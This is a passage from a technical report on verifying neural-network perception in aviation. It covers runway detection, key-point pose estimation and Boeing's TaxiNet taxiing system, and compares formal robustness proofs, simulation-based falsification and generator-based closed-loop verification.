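| Brightness | 0.008 | 2.0 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | varies by pixel | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | varies by pixel | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | varies by pixel | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The noise and brightness percentages all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 36, so four images were presumably left out, perhaps because their initial boxes were poor. The contrast percentages fit a total of 97 images. Comparisons among the three changes therefore need care, but comparing the two bounds within each row is still valid.

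The exact bound adds almost no computing time, since nearly all the computation goes into finding the edge ranges. But it proves little when those ranges are loose. When the team used CROWN-IBP, a faster hybrid that uses intervals for the inner layers, the exact bound proved only 8.3% of the images stable at a noise limit of 0.0004, and the naive bound proved none. Reaching 97.2% required both the exact bound and tighter ranges.

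These noise limits are very small. A limit of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one grey level (1/255 ≈ 0.0039), the smallest amount by which a pixel from an ordinary 8-bit camera can change. If the network receives the camera's own pixels, the original is therefore the only real image in the perturbation set. Averaging several camera pixels into one can produce differences smaller than one grey level. The brightness results are slightly more useful because their limits are one to two grey levels.

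The team also analysed images from one approach to a runway, allowing brightness changes of up to 0.002, or half a grey level. The proofs failed mostly while the aircraft was far away, and for one distant image the lower bound on the IoU fell to 0.34. This is probably partly because the runway looks small from a distance. Moving both side edges in by one pixel leaves a 140-pixel-wide box with 99% of its width, but a 7-pixel-wide box with 71%. The team regards the failures as a design flaw of its small network and suggests either a safety net around it or training that rewards tight bounds. Since 0.34 is only a lower bound and CROWN doesn't produce a counterexample, the network may draw a better box on every allowed image.

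The team did not specify the distance or threshold at which a detector should be stable. The system's designers have to decide both. If the landing function starts at 3,000 metres, instability at 6,000 metres may be harmless, as long as the system ignores the detector until the function starts.

### A close box can still cut off the runway

A high IoU doesn't guarantee that the next network can work. In the example above, the box that passes with an IoU of 0.64 cuts off all four corners of the runway, because it stops one unit short of the true box's top and bottom edges. Seen from the approach, the runway's far corners lie on the top edge and its near corners on the bottom edge.

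*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), a study with Airbus co-authors, states that pose estimation becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. It therefore counts a detection as robust only if the IoU reaches its threshold and the predicted box covers the entire true box. To achieve this, it widens predicted boxes by a margin derived statistically from earlier errors.

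For a network that outputs edges directly, full coverage is easier to prove than a minimum IoU. Each predicted edge must lie on or outside the corresponding true edge, which gives four simple comparisons that standard verifiers accept without special treatment. CROWN's ranges also show how much margin the box needs. If no edge can lie more than one unit inside the true box, adding a margin of one unit on every side guarantees that the box contains the whole runway. The manufacturer would still want an upper limit on the size of the box, since a box around the entire image also covers the runway.

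### Detectors closer to those in use

The small Airbus and ONERA network outputs four numbers. Detectors such as SSD and YOLO instead start from hundreds or thousands of fixed "anchor" boxes spread over the image. For each anchor, the network predicts how far to shift and stretch the box and assigns a score for how likely it is to contain an object. The software then picks the box with the highest score. A proof has to cover both the predictions and this selection, because a change to the image could give a poorly fitting box the highest score.

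Brückner and colleagues, from Imperial College London and the company Safe Intelligence, extended the Venus verifier to such detectors. Their method computes a range of possible confidence values for each anchor. If one box's confidence is between 0.5 and 0.9 and another's is between 0.7 and 0.8, either could have the highest confidence, so both have to meet the requirements. A box whose confidence cannot exceed 0.6 could not have the highest and needs no further check.

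Brückner and colleagues also found a better way to bound the IoU. Anchor-based networks predict a box's centre and size, and converting these to separate ranges for the edges ignores that the edges depend on the same centre and size. Suppose the true and predicted boxes are both 10 by 10, and the predicted centre can be off by up to 1.5 units in each direction. The worst IoU is then about 0.57. Separate ranges would let each edge move 1.5 units independently, so the box could shrink to 7 by 7, with an IoU of 0.49. They instead keep the centre and size linked, and find the exact minimum by checking at most 169 combinations of critical points.

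They trained an SSD detector with 11.3 million parameters and two versions of YOLOv3-tiny with 8.7 million each on LARD images. For each model they drew 50 images at random from those it handled correctly. These are the numbers of images proven robust with inputs of 128 by 128 pixels:

| Limit | SSD, brightness | SSD, contrast | YOLOv3, brightness | YOLOv3, contrast | YOLOv3, motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
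| 0.05 | 45 | 47 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 42 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 30 | 42 | 43 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The verifier decided all but three of these cases, and those three were all for SSD at a brightness limit of 0.5. A brightness limit of 0.1 is 26 grey levels, compared with two in the largest brightness test by the Airbus and ONERA team. The networks and images differ, but much of the improvement probably comes from splitting. Brightness, contrast and this type of blur each have only one free number, so Venus can divide the problem into smaller parts until the bounds are tight enough. When Brückner and colleagues put the earlier team's IoU bound into their verifier, it proved about as many images as it did with their own bound. Their bound was more than 50% tighter but took longer to compute, so with the looser bound the verifier could compensate by splitting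 more often.

The tests don't include noise that varies from pixel to pixel, which was by far the hardest change for both the taxiing classifier and the small runway detector. The new results therefore don't show that a detector can now be proven robust to realistic levels of this noise.

The networks were also somewhat simplified. The usual versions contain max-pooling layers, which shrink the data by keeping the largest value in each small block. Finding the largest value would require many more splits, so Brückner and colleagues used the average instead, which slightly reduced precision. A manufacturer relying on these proofs would have to fly the version with averages. The image resolution is low as well. A runway that is seven pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel image is less than one pixel wide at 128. The 64-pixel version of YOLOv3 was more robust than the 128-pixel version but much less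 accurate, so a developer who compared models only by number of proofs would choose the worse detector.

In one counterexample, a change to the image that left the runway plainly visible reduced the IoU from 0.89 to 0.11. An engineer can show such an image to a colleague without explaining verification theory.

All these proofs assume one runway per image, but most large airports have several. With several objects, the software must decide which overlapping boxes are duplicates and delete them, a step called non-maximum suppression. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes this step by estimating the network's output ranges from random image changes and then formally verifying suppression within those ranges. Because the ranges are estimates, the result holds only with some probability, and Brückner and colleagues report that the method can certify detectors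 that are not robust, even when the detectors are small. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the object-detection problems in the annual verification competition define robustness on the network's raw outputs, before any software turns these into final boxes, so they leave suppression out.

### Boeing's runway key points

The step after detection has received less attention. In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues from Imperial College, Boeing and Safe Intelligence examined a prototype that Boeing had built for automatic landing. It looks for 16 key points: the four corners of the runway, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings.

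The prototype uses a U-Net, a network that compresses an image through a series of layers and then expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. It has 75 layers, about 2 million parameters and about 1.6 million non-linear elements, such as ReLUs. For each key point, it outputs a "heatmap" that scores how likely each pixel is to be that point. The software takes the highest-scoring pixel in each heatmap and passes all 16 positions to PnP.

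This makes each key point a classification problem in which every pixel is a class. The image is 112 by 112 pixels, so each key point has 12,544 possible answers. Kouvaros and colleagues called the network robust if adding noise or changing the brightness or contrast within a set limit left all 16 of its answers on the original image unchanged. A key point that the network originally put in the wrong place therefore passes if it stays there.

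They had to rebuild much of Venus to handle the shortcuts and the size of the network. The new version first computes quick, loose bounds to find units that are always on or always off, and uses the slower methods only on the rest. With a limit of three hours per problem, it gave these results for 20 images:

| Change | Limit | Proven robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
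| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise | 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The formula as published multiplies the image by a number between −0.05 and 0.05, which would make the image almost black. The contrast limits presumably describe how far the multiplier may differ from 1.

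Two images failed within a brightness limit of 0.0005, about an eighth of a grey level, but only two more failed when the limit was a hundred times larger. In the first two images, a pair of neighbouring pixels probably had almost equal scores, so a tiny change moved the answer from one to the other. The definition counts a one-pixel move as a failure, just as it would a jump across the image. Whether a one-pixel move matters depends on the geometry. Each pixel of the small image replaces a block of about 36 by 28 pixels in the original 4,000-by-3,096 photograph, so even a perfectly stable answer is fairly coarse.

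Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that the network would probably introduce errors into the pose estimate in service, because many of the counterexamples look identical to the original image. That is plausible, but they analyze only the key points, not the resulting error in pose. PnP fits one pose to all 16 points, so a small error in one of them may change the pose very little.

Another test confined the noise to the area around each key point, as a rough model of a partly obscured scene. The network was robust on every image when noise of up to 0.01 affected neighbourhoods of size 2, and on none when the neighbourhoods had size 64. This gives a developer some idea of how much of the image can be disturbed at once, but real obstructions such as dirt and glare change pixels by far more than 0.01.

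### Why the smaller tolerance isn't enough

The Airbus and ONERA team put its results for the detector together with Boeing's for the key points, in what it described as a naive combination. For each type of change, it took the smaller of the two limits:

| Change | Share of images proven | Detector | Key-point network | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 0.0002 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Brightness | 100% | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
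| Brightness | 90% | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Brightness | 80% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Contrast | 100% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Contrast | 90% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a noise limit of 10⁻⁸ is about 1/390,000 of a grey level. Boeing's system shrinks its photographs, so some values fall between grey levels. But even if it averages all of the roughly 1,000 camera pixels in a block, changing one of them by one grey level changes the average by about 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 400 times the limit. The limit is also smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers in the 32-bit format that most neural networks use, for any pixel brighter than an eighth of full white. A proof at this limit therefore covers hardly any image except the original.

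The key-point network may still tolerate noise above 10⁻⁸. Kouvaros and colleagues published no results between 10⁻⁸ and 0.001, and at 0.001 more than half of the images were undecided. The largest noise limit at which all 20 images are robust could be almost anywhere in that range, which spans a factor of 100,000. Runs at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ would have been much more informative than the one at 10⁻¹³.

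The upper end of that range is the most relevant to a real camera. Averaging 1,000 camera pixels would reduce the sensor noise assumed for the taxiing classifier to a standard deviation of about 0.0003, and five standard deviations are about 0.0016. Even at 0.001, Venus found counterexamples for eight of the 20 images. Random noise may almost never produce these worst cases, but they rule out a proof for those images at a realistic limit.

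Taking the smaller limit also assumes that the two networks receive the same image apart from the noise. That is true of a key-point network that works on the whole image, as Boeing's does, but then the detector plays no part in estimating the pose. In the usual landing system, the second network receives a crop positioned by the detector's bounding box. Noise in the camera image can move the box, which shifts everything in the crop.

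A box of the correct size can slide sideways by a third of its width and still reach an IoU of 0.5. The key-point proof, however, covers only small changes to one fixed crop, and shifting the crop by even one pixel can exceed them. In the earlier example, a white marking that moved onto dark asphalt changed a pixel by 0.6, which is 60 million times the noise limit of 10⁻⁸. The combined limits are therefore not valid for a system with a moving crop, unless someone also shows that the crop stays still.

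Noise of 10⁻⁸ should move the edges of the box by only a tiny fraction of a pixel, so rounding them to whole pixels would normally give the same crop as before. A developer would only have to check that no edge lies right at the point where rounding changes. The contrast limit of 0.005 is more of a concern, because larger changes to the image can move the box by whole pixels.

One sound way to combine the proofs is to list every crop that CROWN's edge ranges allow and prove the key points for each one, with noise added. If each edge can land on any of five pixel positions, there are 5⁴ = 625 crops. Alternatively, the system could round the edges outwards to a coarse grid, such as multiples of 32 pixels. Small movements of the box would then rarely change the crop, and whenever all the possible boxes lead to the same crop, the smaller of the two limits is valid. This loses some resolution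 because the crop is larger than necessary. The developer would also need the true positions of the key points in every crop, because their coordinates change with the crop.

The lower of the two percentages also can't be used as the robustness of the combined system. If each network is robust on 80% of the images, the two could fail on different ones, so only 60% would be certain to pass both. In this case the networks have no common set of images because the teams used different data, and nobody designed the two networks to work together.

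### From pixels to position

Even a sound combination would prove only that key points stay at the same pixels, but a landing system's requirements are in metres and degrees. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, works backwards from the permitted pose error to the permitted key-point errors. Its example task is to find a parked airliner's pose relative to a camera from 23 key points on the aircraft's surface.

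PnP has no simple formula, but for small errors its effect is nearly linear:

$$\delta\xi \approx M\,\delta v.$$

Here $\delta v$ lists the horizontal and vertical errors of all the key points, $\delta\xi$ lists the three rotation errors and three position errors, and the matrix $M$ comes from analyzing how the best-fitting pose changes when the key points move. A limit on each pose error then becomes a linear condition on all the key-point errors together.

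Luo and colleagues gave each key point its own tolerance because the verifiers they used could not handle conditions that link several points. They made the tolerances as large as possible while ensuring that the pose stays acceptable for any combination of errors within them. Points with little influence on the pose get larger tolerances than critical ones.

Setting a separate tolerance for each point can be much too strict. Suppose a system estimates distance from the gap between the left and right corners of a runway, and sideways position from the midpoint between them. The pose estimate is acceptable if the gap is wrong by at most 2 pixels and the midpoint by at most 5. If the corners have equal, separate tolerances, each can be only 1 pixel, because one corner might move left and the other right. But if both corners move 4 pixels to the right, the gap is unchanged and the midpoint is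 off by 4, so separate tolerances reject an acceptable estimate. A brightness change or a slight blur might well shift neighbouring points together in this way.

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) removes the restriction. Its verifier first calculates a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce. It then uses a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, to search that set for a combination of heatmaps whose highest pixels would give an unacceptable pose. If there is none, the verifier has proved that the network's heatmaps cannot lead to an unacceptable pose. Otherwise it returns "unknown", because the set also contains heatmaps that the network never produces.

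They tested both methods on 200 photographs of parked airliners, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. These are the results when one object, such as a person or vehicle, appears beside the airliner without overlapping it:

| Permitted error in rotation | Permitted error in position (three axes) | Images acceptable before any change | Passed random tests | Proven with joint tolerances | Proven with separate tolerances |
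|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 4, 4 and 20 m | 200 | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 5° | 2, 2 and 10 m | 198 | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 2° | 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 190 | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 1° | 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 97 | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

The percentages are based on the images in the third column. At the strictest tolerance, only 97 of the original 200 images are acceptable before any alteration, and 10 of those, or 5% of the 200, were proved robust. In a test with 100 random alterations, 86 of the 97 passed, so between 10 and 86 are robust.

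Proofs were harder when objects covered part of the airliner. With four objects and the loosest tolerance, the joint method proved 51.6% of the images robust and the separate method 31.0%, although every image passed the random tests. Luo and Liu also tried brightness changes of one or two grey levels and contrast changes of up to 1%, and got results similar to those for objects beside the airliner.

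Both studies describe image changes by blending. The perturbation set contains the original photograph, one or more altered versions, and every weighted average of them. Luo and colleagues criticise the earlier Boeing study for covering only very slight changes. They prefer blending to independent noise because the altered versions can show weather, blur or dust on the lens. Blending also keeps the number of free variables small.

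However, the images between the originals may not be realistic. An average of two photographs of a person in different places contains two half-transparent people, and no person in between. Blending can also misrepresent fog. In the earlier example, fog left 37% of the contrast at the near end of a runway and 2% at the far end. An even blend of that image with the clear one keeps about 68% and 51%, but real fog that leaves 68% at the near end would leave only about 22% at the far end. A proof for the blends therefore doesn't cover all the lighter fogs, even though it covers both ends of the range. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that blending can't represent a change in viewpoint, which happens continuously during an approach.

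The linear approximation for PnP leaves another gap. In the single-runway example, it predicts that the estimated distance at 6,000 metres changes by about 900 metres per pixel of runway width. The actual error is about 1,060 metres if the runway is one pixel too narrow and about 780 metres if it is one pixel too wide. With a limit of 900 metres, a one-pixel tolerance based on the approximation would therefore accept some estimates that exceed the limit. Luo and colleagues include a scaling factor that shrinks the key-point tolerances to allow for such errors. This makes a violation less likely, but a guarantee in metres requires a proof of how large the approximation error can be at each distance where the system operates.

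## Searching simulated taxiing for failures: Boeing's TaxiNet

The aircraft steers by each position estimate, which changes where the camera is for the next image, so errors can cancel out or build up. Even a guaranteed limit on the error in each image therefore doesn't determine whether the aircraft stays on the runway.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, analysed a version of Boeing's experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, that steers by a simple rule:

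$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the network's estimate of how many metres the aircraft is from the centreline, $\hat\theta$ is its estimate of how many degrees the nose points away from the runway's direction, and $\phi$ is the steering angle in degrees. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second, and its front and back wheels are 5 metres apart.

If the controller updates the steering once a second, a single offset estimate that is wrong by 3 metres makes the aircraft drift about a third of a metre to the side before recovering. If every estimate is wrong by 3 metres in the same direction, the aircraft settles 3 metres from the centreline, because the estimated offset there is zero. A constant heading error of 2.5° has the same effect as a constant offset error of about 1.5 metres. Constant errors of 1 metre and 2° therefore put the aircraft 2.2 metres from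 the centreline if they act in the same direction, and almost cancel if they act in opposite directions.

A test that scores each image separately would give the single error the same score as one image from the constant series. To tell the two cases apart, a team has to run the network, controller and aircraft together in a closed loop.

### TaxiNet and the VerifAI study

Boeing developed TaxiNet for a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. A neural network estimates the cross-track error (the sideways offset from the centreline) and the heading error from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. A hand-written controller then turns these into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026)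 points out that TaxiNet's estimates are purely relative, so it can't determine where on the airport the aircraft is.

A team from Boeing and the University of California used falsification, a search for conditions in which the system breaks the requirement. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes the work. The team used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates simulated tests, checks each run against a requirement, and can use the results to choose further tests. The flight simulator X-Plane generated the camera images and calculated the aircraft's movements.

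Boeing didn't tell the university researchers at first which images it had used for training, so they didn't know where to expect gaps. Boeing disclosed the training set-up after the first round of experiments. The researchers then trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments, with similar results. The published figures are for this copy.

The researchers described the test conditions in Scenic, a programming language in which a variable can have a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Six quantities varied:

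- The aircraft started up to 2,000 metres along the runway, up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, and pointing up to 30° away from it.
- The local time was between 6 am and 6 pm.
- The sky had one of six cloud types, from clear to stormy.
- Two thirds of the runs had no rain. The others had 25% to 100% of the simulator's maximum, with only those cloud types that can produce rain.

The researchers set a lower limit on rain because X-Plane didn't seem to draw any below about 25%. They also tried adding a tyre mark to the runway, but dropped it because it made almost no difference.

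### A requirement with a margin

An aircraft that starts 8 metres from the centreline immediately breaks the 1.5-metre requirement, so the researchers weakened the requirement for these tests. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline during the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

They wrote both versions in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about when something must hold, such as "always" or "eventually, within 10 seconds". A program can check a recorded run against such a formula and also calculate a number $\rho$ that measures how comfortably the run passed or how badly it failed. The literature calls $\rho$ "robustness", but it has nothing to do with local robustness, so "margin" is a clearer name. For the weakened requirement, the standard definition reduces to

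$$\rho = \min_{10 \le t \le 30}\big(1.5 - |\text{CTE}(t)|\big),$$

where CTE is the cross-track error in metres and $t$ the time in seconds. If the aircraft is never more than 1.1 metres off after the tenth second, the margin is 0.4. If it once swings out to 4 metres, the margin is −2.5.

The margin is useful because a search program can use it to measure progress towards a failure before finding one. However, it ignores the first 10 seconds, so an aircraft could leave the runway and return in that time without penalty. Fremont and colleagues sensibly counted runway departures separately.

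VerifAI offers several ways to choose tests. Random sampling draws each test from the Scenic distributions. Halton sampling spaces the tests more evenly, so it needs fewer tests for good coverage. Cross-entropy sampling shifts the distributions towards the conditions that have produced the worst margins so far. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the margin to decide where to test next.

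Random sampling was enough to find failures in TaxiNet. The aircraft met the weakened requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. These figures aren't failure rates for ordinary taxiing, in which an aircraft would rarely be 8 metres off the centreline with its heading off by 30°.

### From failures to causes

VerifAI stores the conditions and the margin of every run in a table. Because there were only six quantities, the researchers could plot the margin against each one.

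The system passed nearly all late-morning runs but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim.

Position along the runway mattered mainly between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the typical margin fell to around −30, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map shows another runway crossing there, and in the simulated images the crossing hides the centreline and edge markings.

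The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am the system did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it was the other way round. A clear afternoon should be easy, since the picture is bright and the system did very well at noon. The researchers compared images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that clouds make the shadow much fainter. They then tested the system under a clear sky, varying only the time of day, and repeated the tests with X-Plane's shadows turned off. Without shadows, the irregular afternoon results disappeared.

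This experiment is a good argument for simulation, because shadows can't be turned off at a real airport. It also revealed a cause of failure that the proofs over small pixel changes don't cover.

The researchers then reran the failed simulations with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run passed, so they attributed all the failures to the network. This is correct in that the controller works when it gets the right numbers, but a different controller might have coped with some of the network's mistakes, for instance by ignoring an estimate several metres from the previous one. It couldn't have corrected an error that stayed constant for many images.

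### Retraining

The researchers next generated new training images from the Scenic program, one image per set of conditions. They kept the number of images and the training settings the same as for the original network, so only the choice of images changed:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
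| Random sample of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton sample of the test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on a wider range of conditions clearly helped, and it removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. But the new networks had an advantage because their training images came from the same simulator, runway and distributions as the tests. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. With about 4,000 runs per network, sampling error alone is roughly one percentage point, and retraining on the same images from different starting weights could change the result by more. EASA's objective on the stability of the learning algorithm would require a manufacturer to check how much retraining changes the result.

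The last network in the table was trained to correct the weakness at the crossing. Half of its training images, instead of a fifth, came from 1,200 to 1,600 metres along the runway. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the crossing, although it still usually strayed several metres from the centreline. Elsewhere on the runway, this network did worse than the two trained on evenly distributed images. Whether it is better overall depends on how often aircraft taxi over the crossing.

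Fremont and colleagues also continued training the second network in the table, using its original images plus 20% more. When the extra images were a random sample, 85% of runs met the requirement. When they came from a distribution that cross-entropy sampling had concentrated on failures, 82% did, no better than before. When they showed only the crossing, the figure fell to 73%. EASA suggests adding counterexamples to the training data, but these results show why a developer who does so should then repeat the whole search, rather than check only that the known failures have become rarer.

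The researchers wrote that a 14% failure rate is "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system. They also noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype not intended for deployment.

### If the search finds nothing

If a later version passed all 4,000 random runs, or 33 hours of taxiing, a developer could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 3 in 4,000 runs, or less than about once every 11 hours. Showing that it fails less than once per 100,000 hours, the limit for a major failure condition, would take about 36 million runs without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for the simulator and the distributions in the Scenic program.

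Random runs can also miss a narrow failure. For example, a failure might happen only within a particular 10 metres of the runway, at headings within a 1° range, during five minutes of the day. A random run has about one chance in 1.7 million of meeting all three conditions, so 4,000 runs would almost certainly miss it. A guided search does better if the margin gets gradually worse near the failure. In one test, cross-entropy sampling needed around 1,200 runs to put 79% of its starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, where the crossing is. If the margin stays normal right up to the failure, it gives the search no information about where the failure is.

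A guided search also concentrates on bad cases, so the share of its runs that fail isn't the failure rate in service. The same is true of an error rate measured over LARD 2.0's evenly spread angles.

The search covers only the conditions that someone thought to vary. The VerifAI study didn't vary the airport, the season or the state of the camera lens, and it had no night scenes. It also didn't check the failures it found against real footage. Fremont and colleagues argue that these failures could easily happen in the real world, which seems likely for dim light and a hidden centreline. The shadow failure is less certain to occur, since the network might respond differently to a real shadow with softer edges. Both passes and failures depend on the simulator, which needs the same validation as synthetic training images.

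### Replacing the camera with a generator

Katz and colleagues tried to use proof instead of sampling. Nobody can mathematically describe every image that looks like a runway, so they trained a second network to generate the images.

They used a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator draws images for a given offset and heading, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the training images. It also takes two numbers, called latent variables, that account for differences between images with the same offset and heading, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

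The taxiing network in this study is a small version that takes grey images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Katz and colleagues connected the generator's output to its input, so the verifier had to deal with four numbers, the offset, the heading and the two latent variables, instead of 128 pixels. The proof then works like this:

1. The program divides the possible offsets and headings into 128 bands each, which makes 16,384 cells.
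2. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles that can result from any offset and heading in the cell and any allowed values of the latent variables.
3. From these angles and the equations of motion, the program calculates a rectangle that contains every state the aircraft could be in one step later, and lists the cells it overlaps.
4. The program marks every cell beyond the runway's edge as a failure, then every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and continues until nothing changes. From all the remaining cells, the aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway.

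The guarantee covers every starting offset on the runway, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards, and the aircraft probably has no time to turn there. Katz and colleagues also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10° reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

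This doesn't contradict the VerifAI results. The runway's edges are 10 metres from the centreline, so staying on the runway is a much weaker requirement than staying within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The proof also didn't cover the dim mornings and moving shadows that caused trouble in the VerifAI study. The generator learned from 10,000 X-Plane images of a single 200-metre stretch, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

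The method also allows for movements the aircraft could not make. In step 2, the program keeps only the range of steering angles for each cell, not which angle goes with which state. If the network estimates perfectly, an aircraft pointing straight ahead steers by 1.48° when it is 2 metres from the centreline and by 0.74° when it is 1 metre away. For a cell that contains both states, the calculation also allows the aircraft 2 metres away to steer by only 0.74°. Step 3 adds more impossible movements by rounding up to whole cells every time.

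Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced both errors by joining the equations of motion to the two networks and chaining several steps of the loop into one large network, which they passed to tools such as α,β-CROWN. The older method's final set of reachable states for the taxiing system was 175% larger than theirs. A smaller set makes it possible to prove stricter requirements, but proving Boeing's 1.5-metre limit would require showing that the whole set fits within that distance.

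### Do generated images stand for real ones?

Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator "does not guarantee safety in the real world". Strictly, the proof doesn't cover X-Plane's images either, because the generator almost never reproduces one exactly. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training image is from the closest image the generator can produce. In their measure, a distance of 1 could mean one pixel changing from white to black, or all 128 pixels changing by about 23 grey levels each.

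This check helped Katz and colleagues choose a generator. One candidate drew only the gaps between centreline dashes, and its distances were clearly larger. A proof about that generator would have been valid but nearly useless, because it would have left out much of the runway. They also excluded extreme values of the latent variables, which often produced visibly flawed images.

A developer could close part of the gap by adding noise. If every simulator image lies within some distance of a generated one, a proof that tolerates noise of that size also covers the simulator's images. Katz and colleagues propose this as future work. But they measured distances only for the training images, so other simulator images could lie farther from any generated one. The gap between simulator and camera images would also remain.

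Unlike a set of simulated runs, the proof narrows down what could cause the real aircraft to fail. For every possible sequence of generated images, it rules out failures that arise from the steering rule, the aircraft's motion and the kind of estimation errors that ordinary runway views cause. If the real aircraft leaves the runway from one of the guaranteed starting positions, the cause must be an image the generator can't produce or a difference between the real aircraft and the equations.

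Recent work has focused on improving the generator. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the GAN with a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities. A proof can then refer to a stated range of conditions, such as lighting, instead of a range of numbers with no direct meaning. On simulated taxiing images not used to train either generator, the new generator's average pixel error was about a fifth lower than that of the same-sized GAN from the original proof. However, a generator with a low average error can still be unable to produce a rare image.

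Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification method on automatic braking for a car instead of repeating the taxiing proof. Their program first samples each of 10,000 cells for failures, which takes little computation, then uses most of its computing time to prove the rest safe. With an existing GAN as the camera, it found failures in 3,464 cells and proved the other 6,536 safe in 1,043 GPU-hours. Cai and colleagues had left 38% of the same problem undecided. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

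A simpler approach replaces the images with a table of error rates. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides TaxiNet's offsets into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and its headings into three. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the error rates for 11,108 images. The network chose the correct offset band for 62% of them and the correct heading band for 70%. Of 398 images from the outermost band on one side, it placed 152, or 38%, in the central band.

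A table like this comes from the network's measured behaviour, so no generator has to imitate the camera. But a model of the loop that draws a new error independently at each step can underestimate how long mistakes last. It gives ten such mistakes in a row a probability of 0.38¹⁰, or about 1 in 16,000, when one mistake may well last for all ten steps, as with the twelve nearly identical images of a No Entry sign. Lasting errors are the kind that pull the aircraft off the centreline.

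### Boeing's taxiing work since

Boeing has since worked on a larger experimental system in partnership with EASA. In the 2024 concept paper, EASA describes how the system receives taxi instructions by radio, plans a route and steers the aircraft along it. It detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and Boeing planned to add cameras to classify the obstacles. The pilots confirm the route and can take over at any time.

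The hazard analysis for this system also starts from the closed loop. Boeing uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which engineers draw the pilots, controllers and automation as feedback loops and identify which control actions could be unsafe, and why. They treat a perception error as a possible cause of a wrong steering or braking command.

In 2025, Boeing tested automated taxiing with a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California. Engineers in a trailer typed the controllers' instructions and sent them to the aircraft, while two pilots monitored it on the runway (Boeing, 2025). According to NASA, the aircraft followed the instructions without further input from the pilot. The team simulated normal airport traffic digitally, so the tests presumably showed more about how well the aircraft follows a route than about how well it recognises real vehicles. Boeing's account gives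 no error rates or distances from the centreline.

The agenda from EASA (2025) lists Dragos Margineantu, a co-author of the VerifAI study, among the Boeing speakers presenting the project at an EASA conference that August. EASA plans to release a report on the partnership once it ends. Boeing regards the tests as a step towards trials at busier airports and may later test on a commercial jetliner.

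## Combining tests, statistics and proofs

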